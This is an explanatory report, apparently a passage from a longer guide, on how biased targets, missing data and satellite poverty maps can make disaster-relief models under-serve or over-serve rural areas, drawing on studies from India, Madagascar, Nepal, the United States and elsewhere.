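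Politicians may also have a stronger reason to direct relief than prevention spending towards people whose votes they want, because voters can see a food delivery more easily than a flood that a culvert prevented. The evidence is mixed, however. Karim and Noy cite earlier research in which governments favoured politically aligned regions when awarding money *before* a disaster.

### Newspapers, radio and votes

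India provides the best-known evidence that publicity affects relief. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, studied 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They began with a model of an election in which some politicians help disaster victims only to win votes. Voters in the model reward politicians who helped, but only if they learn about it, so more news coverage gives these politicians a stronger reason to act.

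To test this, they related each state's relief spending in each year to its flood damage and newspaper circulation:

*g* = *α* + *β* + *δs* + *γ*(*s* × *z*) + *φz* + *u*

In this equation, *g* is relief spending, *s* is crop damage from floods, and *z* is newspaper circulation. *α* accounts for lasting differences between states, *β* accounts for events that affected all states in the same year, and *u* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient *φ* shows whether spending is generally higher where more people buy newspapers. The coefficient *γ* shows whether the same flood damage brings more relief in those places, which bears more directly on fairness.

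Besley and Burgess found a positive effect for both. A 1% rise in circulation went with a 5.5% rise in relief spending. This very large figure describes the general level of spending, not the response to a particular flood. They illustrate the response with a second programme, the public distribution of food. When food production fell by 10%, food distribution rose by 1% in a state with median newspaper circulation and by 2.28% in a state at the 75th percentile.

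States with more newspapers may also be better educated and better governed, which could explain the result. Besley and Burgess offer two good pieces of evidence against this explanation. Only newspapers in local languages had an effect, although education should increase the readership of Hindi and English newspapers too. The result also held when they used newspaper ownership to predict circulation, which is a way to isolate differences in circulation that do not come from the state government's performance. This second test works only if ownership affects relief through circulation alone, which is hard to verify.

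The Indian study has one figure per state per year and does not show who within the state received the money, so it can't confirm that remote villages receive less relief because they have fewer newspapers. More urban states distributed more food, but that difference disappeared once Besley and Burgess accounted for media and politics. With the same adjustments, more urban states spent less on disaster relief. Besley and Burgess suggest that less urban states may have needed more of this relief.

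Francken, Minten and Swinnen (2012), in *The Political Economy of Relief Aid Allocation*, compared much smaller areas in Madagascar. They studied which communes, or local government areas, received aid after Cyclone Gafilo in 2004. Need increased a commune's chance of receiving aid. Among the communes that the cyclone hit, wider radio coverage and stronger political support for the government also increased that chance. Both factors influenced government relief more than aid from local and international agencies. A model trained on the government's records of the cyclone would therefore learn different patterns from one trained on a charity's records.

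Mogge, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Allocation of Humanitarian Aid After a Weather Disaster*, found no evidence that political alignment affected either government or international aid to districts of Mongolia after the extremely cold, snowy winter of 2015–16. They measured need using the government's weather-based risk projections, which were made in advance and so did not depend on who later received aid. They then examined whether a district got any aid and how many households the aid targeted. Projected need was the strongest predictor of international aid but mattered less for the government's own aid.

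### The cost of reaching remote places

Accessibility is the explanation most directly connected with being rural. In Madagascar, communes that were easier to reach were more likely to receive relief. Agencies favoured both accessible and poorer communes, and in an earlier version of the study (2009), Francken and colleagues report that agency aid tended to go to such communes whether or not the cyclone had affected them. Isolation would therefore have reduced a poor commune's chance of receiving agency aid, even though its poverty increased that chance.

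An agency can produce this pattern without prejudice against remote villages. Suppose it has $10,000 and wants to deliver food parcels worth $50 each. Delivery costs $5 per household near the main road and $30 in the hills. The agency can help 181 households near the road but only 125 in the hills, so if it wants to help as many people as possible, it will choose the households near the road. If need is the same in both places, the hill households are still under-served. A model trained on the agency's deliveries would learn to avoid the hills, and it might continue to do so after a new bridge or mobile payments made delivery cheaper.

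A recent case from Madagascar suggests that agencies can overcome some of these obstacles. After Cyclone Fytia in 2026, GiveDirectly sent a team to a remote area with almost no digital infrastructure, where local volunteers used tablets. According to GiveDirectly's *How we got cash to 2,100+ families* (2026), 2,108 families each received about $67 by mobile money 18 days after the storm. The charity chose one area and doesn't compare it with others, so the case doesn't show how common such deliveries are.

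### Equal damage, unequal need

A relief programme can match aid closely to damage and still under-serve poor places. In *Distortions in Aid Allocation of United Nations Flash Appeals* (2019), Eichenauer, Fuchs and colleagues studied the United Nations appeal after Nepal's 2015 earthquake. They looked separately at how many projects agencies proposed for each municipality, how much money the agencies requested, and which proposals donors funded. The distinction matters because a municipality may lose out when donors choose which projects to fund, or much earlier, if no agency proposes a project there.

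The researchers used geophysical estimates of earthquake damage, which do not depend on local officials filing reports. The published version of their paper shows that aid followed these estimates. But among municipalities with similar damage, aid took little account of differences in social and economic vulnerability. Suppose an earthquake destroys half the houses in each of two municipalities, but most families in the first have savings or relatives abroad, while those in the second have neither. The second needs more help to recover, so equal aid would under-serve it. Wherever rural municipalities are poorer, even a model that predicts physical damage perfectly could under-serve them in the same way.

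Local power can also affect who gets aid after it reaches a village. *Targeting of Cyclone Relief within the Village*, a study of kinship and capture by local elites in Fiji, found that food aid went first to kin groups according to their combined losses, and that people then shared it. A distribution list might therefore record one household as the recipient when several ate the food. Elite capture would be a problem in both villages and towns, so comparing their average aid would not reveal it. But it could seriously affect a household-level model, which might learn to select well-connected families.

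### Where the evidence of a rural gap is strongest

Madagascar has the clearest measured gap, because Francken and colleagues found that both accessibility and need affected aid allocation. But the disadvantage there applies to communes that are hard to reach, and a village on a good road might not share it. The Nepalese and Mongolian studies use better measures of need, but they test the effects of vulnerability and politics, and neither establishes an urban-rural gap.

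There is still little evidence that relief under-serves the haor in north-eastern Bangladesh. The figures for 2022 show a severe shortage across the region, and reporters found remote villages without food, but neither source compares those villages with towns that had lost as much. More of Bangladesh's regular risk-reduction money went to poor and flood-prone upazilas than to the largest cities, and in India, disaster relief spending was higher in less urban states after adjusting for media and politics. A developer can't assume from these records that every relief dataset is biased against rural areas, or that correcting for such a bias would improve the next allocation.

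Bangladesh already collects much of the data needed for a proper test of whether remote upazilas receive less relief than towns with equally severe losses. The Needs Assessment Working Group's *North Eastern Flash Flood, May 2022* (2022) includes a table of the government's rice, dry food and cash allocations by upazila and municipality. After the next major flood in the region, in June 2024, agencies spent two days collecting information from households and local informants, then used it to rank upazilas by severity, according to UN Bangladesh (2024). The test would require a ranking and an allocation table for the same flood, and the ranking would have to come from surveys that also reached the remote villages.

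## When past payments or dollar losses stand in for need

Some relief records contain a shortfall for remote places, as in Madagascar after Cyclone Gafilo. If a developer trains a model on such a record with past aid as the target variable, the model will repeat the shortfall even if the record lists every payment accurately. The problem is the choice of target, because past aid measures what an agency paid rather than what people needed. Computer scientists call this problem label bias or target variable bias. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the second name as an umbrella term for the statistical biases that affect proxies.

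### How a past funding rate enters the prediction

Recorded aid can be written as a product:

recorded aid = need × funding rate

The funding rate is the share of need that the agency met in a group of places. Suppose an urban district and a rural district each needed 100 units of aid after a flood. The agency paid the urban district 80 and the rural district 50, so the funding rates were 0.8 and 0.5. A similar flood later leaves each district needing 100 again, and this time the agency has 100 to divide between them. A model that fits the old record perfectly predicts 80 and 50. If the agency divides the money in proportion to these predictions, the districts receive:

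urban: 100 × 80 ÷ 130 = 61.5

rural: 100 × 50 ÷ 130 = 38.5

Their needs are equal, so each should have received 50. An agency that ranked the districts and paid the top one in full would do worse, because the urban district would get all 100. Under either method, the rural district would need 160 before the model predicted as much aid for it as for an urban district needing 100.

In this example, the budget split depends only on the ratio between the two funding rates. If the agency had met half of the need everywhere, the model would predict 50 for each district and the budget would split evenly, although the record would understate every district's need by half. Random errors in the payments also do less harm than a difference in funding rates, because they tend to cancel out over many records, while the difference remains however much data the developer collects.

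The distortion can also favour rural areas. Rural counties in the United States received a double share of Public Assistance per resident. If they needed less than that, a model trained on those payments would give them too much.

An ordinary accuracy check misses the problem. The model's mean absolute error against recorded aid is zero in both districts, so an auditor would conclude that it serves them equally well. But its error against need is 20 in the urban district and 50 in the rural one. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes the same problem in hiring. A company trains a model to predict performance reviews from applicants' CVs, then tests its fairness against those reviews. If the reviewers were biased, the model can pass the test because the test has the same bias.

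### Why deleting the rural label may not help

Deleting the column that marks each district as rural or urban may not fix this. Suppose every rural district in the data is remote and sparsely populated, and no urban district is. Road distance and population density, which the model still uses, then identify the rural districts as reliably as the label did, so the predictions remain 80 and 50.

If no remaining feature differed between the two groups, the gap would disappear. A rural district and an urban district that each needed 100 would have the same inputs, so the model's best prediction for both would be their average recorded aid. With equal numbers of each in the data, that average is 65, and the budget would split 50–50.

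Real features usually fall in between. Suppose they correctly indicate whether a district is rural or urban 90% of the time. The model would then predict 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 53 for a district that looks rural and 77 for one that looks urban. A budget of 100 would split 40.8 to 59.2, and the gap between the predictions would still be 80% of its original size.

The developer could delete distance and density too, but they may contain real information about need. Rebuilding can cost more in remote places, for example, because materials have to travel further. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome. They compared two models trained on the same proxy, one with the feature and one without it. Their result concerns mean squared error, the average of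 the squared differences between prediction and truth:

error with the feature − error without it = *V* − 2*C*

*V* is the extra variation in the proxy that the feature explains, so it is never negative. *C* is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome, among cases that are alike in every other feature. It is positive if the feature tends to move predictions in the right direction and negative if it tends to do the opposite. When *C* is zero or negative, a feature that helps predict the proxy makes predictions of the true outcome worse.

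In the four-village example, past aid at a given flood depth fell by $5 for every kilometre from town. Need depended only on depth, so *C* is zero and the developer should drop distance as an input. A model retrained on depth alone would rank Alder first and Cedar second, which matches their order of need.

If need did fall somewhat with distance, the case for dropping distance would be weaker, but the formula implies that doing so would still reduce the error unless need fell by more than $2.50 per kilometre, half the $5 fall in past aid. The developer can calculate the $5 from the relief records, but the figure for need has to come from a survey or an assumption.

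### The health-care precedent

The best-documented case of this mechanism comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted what each patient would cost, and the health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, which means that their funding rate, as defined above, was lower.

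As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the program predicted *costs* equally well for both groups, so it passed the kind of accuracy check that would also mislead a relief agency.

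*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the effect may differ at other hospitals. It also reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later studied possible remedies using a synthetic version of the data that protected patients' privacy. They kept future cost as the target and changed only the features, comparing a model with 150 features to one with 128 that left out past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller model found more high-need patients, defined as those with at least three chronic diseases the following year, at every programme size. It also enrolled more Black patients. A relief agency with no better target than past payments might similarly gain by leaving earlier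 aid out of its model's features and keeping flood depth and housing conditions.

The 2025 study of racial biases in health data tested AEquity, a method for detecting a distorted target, by comparing total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. AEquity needed 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, to identify the least biased target. This is encouraging for relief agencies, because a survey of about a thousand households is affordable after a large flood.

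But the health researchers could compare spending with illness because their files recorded both. A relief agency would usually have to survey need before it could make a similar comparison.

### Damage in dollars

Damage estimates depend on the price of what people owned. A family that loses a cheap house has a small loss in dollars, even if it has lost everything. These estimates may still seem a safer target than payments because they do not depend on what an agency chose to pay.

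Suppose a flood strikes a hill village and a suburb, and an agency has $1 million to divide in proportion to damage.

| | Hill village | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Value of each home | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Homes destroyed | 40 | 50 |
| Damage | $2.4 million | $15 million |
| Aid | about $138,000 | about $862,000 |
| Aid per destroyed home | about $3,400 | about $17,200 |

The village has 44% of the destroyed homes but gets only 14% of the money. Each family there receives a fifth as much as a family in the suburb because its house was worth a fifth as much. If the families need similar help with food, shelter and a basic home, the village is badly under-served. Even a model that predicted damage perfectly would produce this result, and unrecorded losses would be a further problem.

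Brookings reports that damage assessments for FEMA use the estimated value of assets before the disaster, and argues that this can understate the effect on rural places. Low-value assets can be expensive to replace where builders are scarce and materials must travel a long way. Damage to one facility can also disrupt a whole community if there is no other nearby. If a flood washes out the only bridge into a valley, the cost of the bridge does not include the lost access to work, school and hospital.

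### The National Risk Index and the Kentucky floods

FEMA's National Risk Index shows how dollar measures affect rural places across a whole country. The index estimates the risk from 18 natural hazards before a disaster happens, so it does not measure need afterwards. FEMA's *National Risk Index Technical Documentation* (2023) lists prioritising and allocating resources among its intended uses, but warns against treating it as an absolute measure of risk. The basic formula is:

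risk = expected annual loss × community risk factor

The expected annual loss is calculated from the value exposed to a hazard, how often the hazard occurs each year and the share of value lost each time. FEMA counts damage to buildings, lost farm production and harm to people, and it converts the harm to people into dollars. The community risk factor is higher where residents are more socially vulnerable and where the community is less able to recover.

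The value of exposed buildings can easily outweigh the severity of the hazard in expected dollar losses. Suppose two counties each flood once every ten years. One has $1 billion of exposed buildings and loses 2% of their value in each flood, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. The other has $100 million of exposed buildings and loses 10%, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. The second county loses five times as large a share of its building value in each flood, but its expected loss is half as big.

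In July 2022, more than a foot of rain flooded 13 rural counties in eastern Kentucky and at least 44 people died. Inside Climate News' *The Rural Americans Too Poor for Federal Flood Protections* reports that FEMA's index rated all 13 counties as low risk. The index rated Letcher County, where five people died, as "very low" risk, although it rated the county's flood hazard as relatively high.

Inside Climate News attributes such ratings to how little money these counties stand to lose, and notes that the average home in Letcher costs about $75,000. House prices may matter less than this suggests, because the index uses the cost of replacing buildings, according to GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026). Rural counties also have fewer buildings, which lowers the total regardless of what each one costs. One flood would not prove Kentucky's low flood-risk ratings wrong, since a disaster can strike a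 low-risk place, and "low" in this index refers to expected dollar losses, not to the danger to each resident.

### Total loss and loss per resident

Inside Climate News compares Breathitt County, one of the Kentucky counties, with Hinds County, which contains Mississippi's capital. The index rated Breathitt's overall risk "very low" and Hinds's "relatively moderate". The table also gives each county's 2020 census population.

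| | Hinds County | Breathitt County |
|---|---|---|
| Expected river-flood loss per year | about $15 million | $1.3 million |
| Residents | about 228,000 | about 13,700 |
| Expected loss per resident | about $66 | about $95 |

Hinds has more than 11 times Breathitt's total loss, but Breathitt's loss per resident is over 40% higher. FEMA considered Breathitt relatively vulnerable and its capacity to recover very low, but the community risk factor did not make up for the difference in totals. Breathitt's factor would have had to be more than 11 times that of Hinds for the two flood-risk values to be equal.

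Rumbach (2026), in *Risk and Rurality, Part I*, finds the same reversal nationally. He combined the index with a federal scale that classifies counties from 1, the most metropolitan, to 9, the most rural. Nonmetropolitan counties have 13.9% of the population but 19.9% of the expected annual loss, about one and a half times as much per resident as metropolitan counties. Loss per resident rises fairly steadily as counties become more remote, and in the most rural category it is more than double the metropolitan figure.

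These figures include farm losses, which are concentrated in rural counties. The gap may therefore be smaller for home losses, which are more relevant to household relief. The estimates also rely mostly on past events, so they do not account for climate change.

Ranking counties by total loss puts populous ones first, while ranking by loss per resident favours remote ones, and neither is always the right choice. If an agency divided a flood-prevention budget between Hinds and Breathitt in proportion to total loss, Breathitt would get about 8% of the money with less than 6% of the two counties' residents. Its residents would get more per head, as their higher risk warrants. But if the agency ranked counties by total loss and funded only those above a cut-off, Hinds would come first because it has more people, and Breathitt might get nothing.

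The size of the areas matters for the same reason. FEMA calculates a county's risk by adding up the values for its census tracts, small areas that usually have a few thousand residents each. Merging two counties could therefore raise their rating without changing anyone's risk. Comparing tracts largely avoids this problem because their populations are closer in size.

One federal programme does use tracts. In 2023, FEMA used the index to choose 483 of them as Community Disaster Resilience Zones, which can receive extra support. The Daily Yonder (2024) reports that rural people make up 35% of the population of these zones, compared with 14% of the country. The law also directs FEMA to consider vulnerability and resilience, so the use of tracts probably doesn't fully explain the high rural share. Still, the zones are good evidence that the index doesn't always put rural places at a disadvantage,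 even though the same data gave Kentucky's counties low ratings.

FEMA publishes another measure that adjusts for low property values. Its *Expected Annual Loss* defines a loss rate as the share of a community's total value expected to be lost each year. In the flood example above, the village lost 40% of its housing value and the suburb lost 5%, so a ranking by share would put the village first. But a share does not show how many people need help, so a hamlet that lost three of its four houses would rank above both places.

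### The current version of the index

The Kentucky ratings come from the March 2023 version of the index and may have changed since. The current data are version 1.20.0, from December 2025, according to AmeriGEOSS's *Tornado Risk Index Rating, County, National Risk Index*. That month, FEMA moved the index into its Resilience Analysis and Planning Tool, an online map. FEMA (2025) said the update improved the index's methods for inland flooding and its historic loss ratios for every hazard. Both changes could affect the Kentucky counties' ratings.

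GAO notes that FEMA's new flood estimates use loss rates based on a single-family house built on a concrete slab, with a replacement cost of $250,000. Mobile homes and older wooden houses may suffer very different damage from the same depth of water. State officials also told GAO that the index misrepresents sparsely populated areas, where data are inconsistent.

At the same time, FEMA replaced its measure of social vulnerability, an index from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with a Census Bureau product. An expert group had judged the Census product unsuitable in 2022. FEMA officials told GAO that they adopted it to fit the administration's priorities while complying with the law. The change altered the vulnerability values of more than half of counties, but FEMA did not test how it affected their overall risk scores.

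GAO recommended such tests. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, rejected the recommendation, partly because it plans no further updates to the index. Without those tests, it's hard to know whether a rural county's new rating reflects better flood data or a different definition of vulnerability.

### The case for measuring in dollars

Dollar measures have advantages, and FEMA chose them after considering an alternative. In January 2019, it asked dozens of experts to compare two drafts of the index, one based on expected losses in dollars and the other on unitless scores. The experts considered both valid but clearly preferred dollars, which they found more robust and more useful for planning.

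Measuring losses in dollars lets an analyst add flood losses to hail losses without inventing weights for each. An agency can also compare expected losses with the cost of preventing them, and check the estimates against losses in past disasters. For public works, the repair bill may be close to the actual need. A county that must replace a $2 million bridge needs about $2 million, whatever its residents earn.

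The case for using dollar losses to measure need is weaker for household relief. A larger payment for a more expensive house makes sense if a programme aims to compensate owners for lost property. But when the aim is to give every family a safe place to live, the price of the old house is a poor guide to how much help the family needs. A developer therefore has to know the purpose of the aid before choosing what the model should predict.

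Even then, several targets may be reasonable. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) examines cases where limited resources force a choice and no target is clearly best. An agency that wants to rehouse families could predict the number of uninhabitable homes, the cost of making them safe, or the number of families who cannot pay for repairs. Before choosing, it could rank places by each target and look closely at those that would get aid under one but not another.

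## Rural losses missing from the data, and the prediction errors that follow

Even a model with a sensible target, such as the number of uninhabitable homes, needs an accurate count of those homes. In rural areas, the count may be too low because assessors couldn't reach the damage, the local government had no one to document it, or residents never applied for aid. A model trained on these incomplete records may then predict too little need in the places where losses are hardest to record.

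### Damage that nobody documents

In the United States, the first gaps can appear in the preliminary damage assessment, which depends partly on local staff. State officials told GAO (2021) that larger cities can hire a contractor to manage disaster recovery, while small towns and rural areas may not be able to afford one. GAO's *Small Business Administration* (2024) adds that some rural communities have no money to create or staff an emergency management department, and that debris can close the roads into them. These accounts explain why rural damage might go unrecorded, but they do not measure how much goes unrecorded.

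Some disaster declarations also require a minimum number of damaged properties, which sparsely populated places have found hard to reach. If the minimum is 25 homes, a hamlet that loses 15 of its 20 homes does not qualify, but a town that loses 25 of its 5,000 does. Congress has since let the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to both households and businesses after disasters, declare a rural disaster when as few as one qualifying property has significant damage, if other conditions are met.

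Some losses are missing from the data because a state decides not to request aid, so even a dataset that includes refused requests would omit them. Officials in two of the 11 states that GAO interviewed for its 2025 report said they do not request household aid because they assume they will be denied. They may be too pessimistic. FEMA's guidance, which uses data from 2008 to 2016, puts the approval rate at 10% for requests with the lowest cost-to-capacity ratios, but GAO calculated a rate of 25% for 2020 to 2023.

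### People who do not apply

The SBA's loan files show how rural and urban applicants fared at each stage, and GAO analysed applications for disasters in fiscal years 2017 to 2022.

| Stage | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 1,165,635 applications | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Applications that met the minimum requirements | 75% | 68% |
| Of those, loans approved | about 40% | about 40% |
| Approved loans later cancelled | 29% | 23% |

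The programme may well treat rural and urban applicants alike, but an audit of approvals alone would miss a difference in who applies. About 20% of Americans live in rural areas by the census definition that GAO used, so a rural resident was only about three-quarters as likely as an urban one to file an application. Rural survivors may have missed out, or the disasters of those years may have hit cities harder. The loan files don't show which explanation is right, because they contain no count of households that suffered damage and did not apply.

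Suppose a flood damages 1,000 uninsured homes in a city and 1,000 in the surrounding countryside. In the city, 600 owners apply for loans and 300 get them, compared with 300 and 150 in the countryside. The approval rate is 50% in both places, but the city gets twice as many loans for the same number of damaged homes.

GAO's interviews suggest several reasons rural survivors might not apply. Mobile and internet service is often poor, and few communities have public transport to a recovery centre. Local officials in all three disaster areas that GAO visited said survivors did not know that the SBA lends to homeowners. Some rural residents distrust the federal government, and many prefer to deal with someone in person. GAO warns that these obstacles may not be unique to rural areas.

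In February 2024, GAO recommended that the SBA's outreach plan distinguish between rural and urban communities. The SBA agreed and drafted instructions for identifying rural communities, but in June 2025 it was still working on the final guide, and GAO kept the recommendation open. GAO's *Disaster Loan Program* (2026) found that the SBA had not changed how it allocates staff or recovery centres. A 2023 rule gives rural borrowers higher home loan limits and more time before repayments start, but it helps only people who apply.

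### The end of door-to-door registration

FEMA used to send teams from house to house to tell survivors about aid and register them for it. FEMA ended this practice in June 2025, and the teams now work at fixed sites such as libraries and fire stations. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2026) reports that federal and state officials are concerned about survivors who can't get to a centre, including older and disabled people, rural residents, and those without a phone or internet.

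FEMA argued that the teams accounted for less than 2% of registrations, and recent figures support this. According to GAO, the teams registered over 52,000 applicants after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the 2025 Los Angeles fires and the July 2025 Texas floods, out of about 2.9 million applications, or 1.8%. But a national percentage doesn't show how much any one place relied on the teams. Suppose the teams handle 2,000 of 100,000 registrations, including 1,500 of the 10,000 from remote villages. If half of the people they registered would have applied some other way, ending the visits would reduce total registrations by 1% but registrations from the villages by 7.5%.

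FEMA's data do not show how many team registrations were rural. South Carolina officials said the teams were valuable after Helene because they told people in less populated areas about the aid. Another state's officials said they would need to train their own staff for this work, particularly in rural areas. The teams were also useful in Los Angeles, where they reached nearly 27,000 people after the fires and found more than 4,000 who were eligible.

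About 70% of applicants use FEMA's website. Those who can't may have to call a helpline that is least reliable just after a disaster. On July 7, 2025, three days after the Texas floods began, 84% of calls went unanswered. In the two weeks after Hurricane Milton, the daily share of unanswered calls reached 77%, and the average wait peaked at two and a quarter hours. FEMA says it gives priority to people registering for the first time, so it probably lost fewer registrations than these figures suggest. The problem was mainly staffing, as FEMA had cut its extra call capacity by about half before the Texas floods. But an unanswered call matters more to a household that has no internet connection and that no one visits in person.

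### Missing values and zeros

How a developer handles gaps in the data can change the estimate as much as the gaps do. Suppose a flood hits ten villages. Assessors reach six and find an average of 30 ruined homes in each. They never reach the other four because the flood has destroyed the roads, and those villages have lost an average of 55 homes each. The true average across all ten is 40.

If the database stores the four villages' empty records as zeros, the average falls to 18. If the developer drops those villages, the average is 30, which is still too low because the worst-hit places were the hardest to reach.

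Dropping the villages that were never assessed can also make average damage look too high, if assessors visited only the villages that reported severe damage. The developer can't tell from the file alone whether the average is too high or too low, so filling the gap requires information that doesn't depend on an assessor's visit or an application. Satellite images could provide this because they cover remote villages as well as cities.

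### A ten-country test of satellite poverty maps

Poverty maps based on satellite images can be less accurate for some villages than for others, even when the images cover every village. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested for this in Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. They simulated the aid programmes and studied only poverty, which is one part of need after a disaster. But agencies have used such maps to choose areas for real social assistance in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

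The researchers took their measure of wealth from household surveys and censuses. The measure was an index of household assets in eight countries, income in the United States, and estimated consumption in India. They averaged it over small regions, ranging from a village or neighbourhood to a municipality. Each survey also included an urban or rural label for each region.

They then described each region's satellite images with about 4,000 numbers. A program produces these by applying a fixed set of random filters to the image and recording how strongly each one responds to textures and colours. The filters aren't designed to detect roofs or roads, but the numbers differ between a dense town and open fields.

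A ridge regression linked these numbers to wealth. It predicts wealth as a weighted sum of the image features, choosing the weights *β* to minimise

average of (true wealth − predicted wealth)² + *λ* × (sum of the squared weights).

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights. Without the second term, the model would fit accidental patterns, because a country such as Honduras had only about 850 regions for training, far fewer than the number of features. The researchers trained the model on a random 75% of each country's regions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits.

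They measured accuracy mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 when the model ranks regions by wealth perfectly and about 0 when its ranking is no better than chance. Across whole countries, the average was between 0.71 and 0.83. Among rural regions alone, it was between 0.40 and 0.82, and among urban regions alone, between 0.51 and 0.74.

The model ranked rural regions more accurately than urban ones in seven countries, and less accurately only in Colombia, Peru and the United States. But in every country, its national accuracy was clearly higher than its accuracy for at least one of the two groups.

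Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from countryside. Towns are richer on average and easy to recognise from above. In Honduras, the model's wealth predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82 with true wealth. A model trained only to predict whether a region was urban reached 0.75, though it would be of little use for ranking villages. Part of the drop in accuracy within rural areas would occur with any imperfect measure, because villages differ less in wealth from each other than from cities, so an error of the same size changes their order more often.

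### Who would have received the aid

Aiken and colleagues next simulated a programme that gives aid to the poorest 20% of regions. They compared the regions selected using the satellite model with those selected using survey data. The table shows the percentage of selected regions that were rural, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Country | Using survey wealth | Using satellite predictions | Difference in percentage points |
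|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4 | 92.4 | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 88.9 | 84.7 | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7 | 96.3 | −3.5 |
| Kenya | 90.9 | 87.6 | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 93.1 | 90.7 | −2.4 |
| Mexico | 90.2 | 88.5 | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8 | 96.5 | −1.3 |
| India | 100.0 | 99.3 | −0.7 |
| United States | 50.0 | 52.1 | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 90.3 | 93.6 | +3.3 |

Rural areas got 1 to 5 percentage points less than their share in eight countries and 2 to 3 points more in the other two. These modest gaps understate the number of mistakes. Nationally, the model identified only 54% to 71% of the regions that belonged in the poorest fifth, so at least 29 of every 100 selected regions were selected wrongly. In Peru, only about 8 of every 100 selected regions were urban. Most of the mistakes there were therefore cases where aid went to a less poor rural region in place of a poorer one, which would not show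 up in a comparison of rural and urban totals.

Accuracy usually fell further when a programme covered only one type of area. A programme for the poorest fifth of rural regions identified between 38% and 73% of them, depending on the country. Disaster relief could have the same problem, since a flood may hit only villages and leave the model no contrast between town and country to use.

### Predictions pulled towards the average

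Aiken and colleagues suggest two causes for the gaps. One is that predictions tend to be less extreme than the true values. When an image gives only weak evidence about wealth, a model that minimises squared error predicts a value close to the average. Because rural regions are poorer than average and urban ones richer, the model tends to overestimate wealth in rural regions and underestimate it in urban ones.

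This changes which regions get aid when the gap between urban and rural predictions shrinks more than the differences within each group. If every prediction moved towards the average in the same proportion, the regions would stay in the same order and aid would not be affected. Suppose a village has a true wealth score of −1.0 and a town neighbourhood has −0.9, where 0 is the national average. The model overestimates rural scores by 0.2 and underestimates urban scores by 0.2, so it predicts −0.8 for the village and −1.1 for the neighbourhood. If there is money for only one, the neighbourhood gets it, although the village is poorer.

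To test whether the satellite data caused the problem, the researchers added random errors of a similar size to the survey data. This also made rural regions look too rich relative to urban ones, often by more than the satellite model had. In countries where nearly all of the poorest places are rural, any inaccurate measure of poverty can therefore reduce aid to rural areas, because most of the poor places it overlooks are rural.

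### Buildings as a sign of wealth

The other proposed cause disadvantages the urban poor. If the model relies heavily on built-up land as a sign of wealth, it will overestimate the wealth of a crowded, poor city district. Suppose such a district has a true wealth score of −1.2, but the model predicts −0.3 because most places with as many buildings are richer. A village with a true score of −0.8, predicted correctly, would get aid first even though it is less poor.

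Aiken and colleagues think this effect dominates in the Philippines and the United States, where the model gave rural areas too much. Random errors in the survey data shifted the allocation away from rural areas there, so the excess must come from something specific to the satellite predictions.

The evidence for this explanation is strongest in the United States. Across the 100 simulations there, rural areas received more excess aid when predicted wealth followed predicted urbanisation more closely, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation was 0.19 in the Philippines and close to zero elsewhere. The strength of the link between wealth and urbanisation also does not fully explain the differences between countries. It was weaker in India and Mexico than in the Philippines, yet rural areas in both lost aid. A developer working in a country outside the ten studied would have to test whether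 the errors give rural areas too much aid or too little.

### Two recalibrations that need a reliable rural label

Recalibration means adjusting predictions or cut-offs separately for each group so that they match measured values. Aiken and colleagues tried two versions. In both, they learned the adjustments from the training regions and applied them to the test regions.

Mean calibration shifts all predictions in a group by the same amount, so that the group's average prediction equals its average true wealth. In the example of the village and the town neighbourhood, it would subtract 0.2 from the rural prediction and add 0.2 to the urban one. The scores would return to −1.0 and −0.9, so the village would get the aid. In the simulations, mean calibration often brought allocations closer to those based on survey data and slightly improved overall accuracy in some countries.

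But mean calibration always moves aid towards rural areas, because it widens the gap between the two groups. That makes matters worse when the model already misses the urban poor. The poor city district would go from −0.3 to −0.1 and fall even further behind the village. In the Philippines and the United States, mean calibration could increase the excess aid to rural areas, and in Mexico it created an excess.

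Selection threshold calibration sets a separate cut-off for each group without changing the predictions. If 97% of the poorest regions in the training data are rural, the programme reserves 97% of its places for rural regions. With true urban and rural labels, this removed the statistically detectable gap in all ten countries. The researchers expected this because the training and test regions were random samples of the same country. An agency that used shares from an old survey, or from another country, could not rely on getting the same result.

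Neither mean calibration nor threshold calibration changes the order in which the model ranks villages. Mean calibration shifts every rural score by the same amount, and threshold calibration only determines how far down the rural list the aid goes. Both can correct the rural total, but neither can correct the position of a remote village that the model ranks too low among villages.

When the researchers replaced the true labels with labels predicted from the satellite images, mean calibration no longer brought a significant improvement in most countries, and threshold calibration no longer reduced the bias. This happened even though the model predicted urban status well from the images. Given one urban and one rural region, it gave the urban one the higher urban score 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the country.

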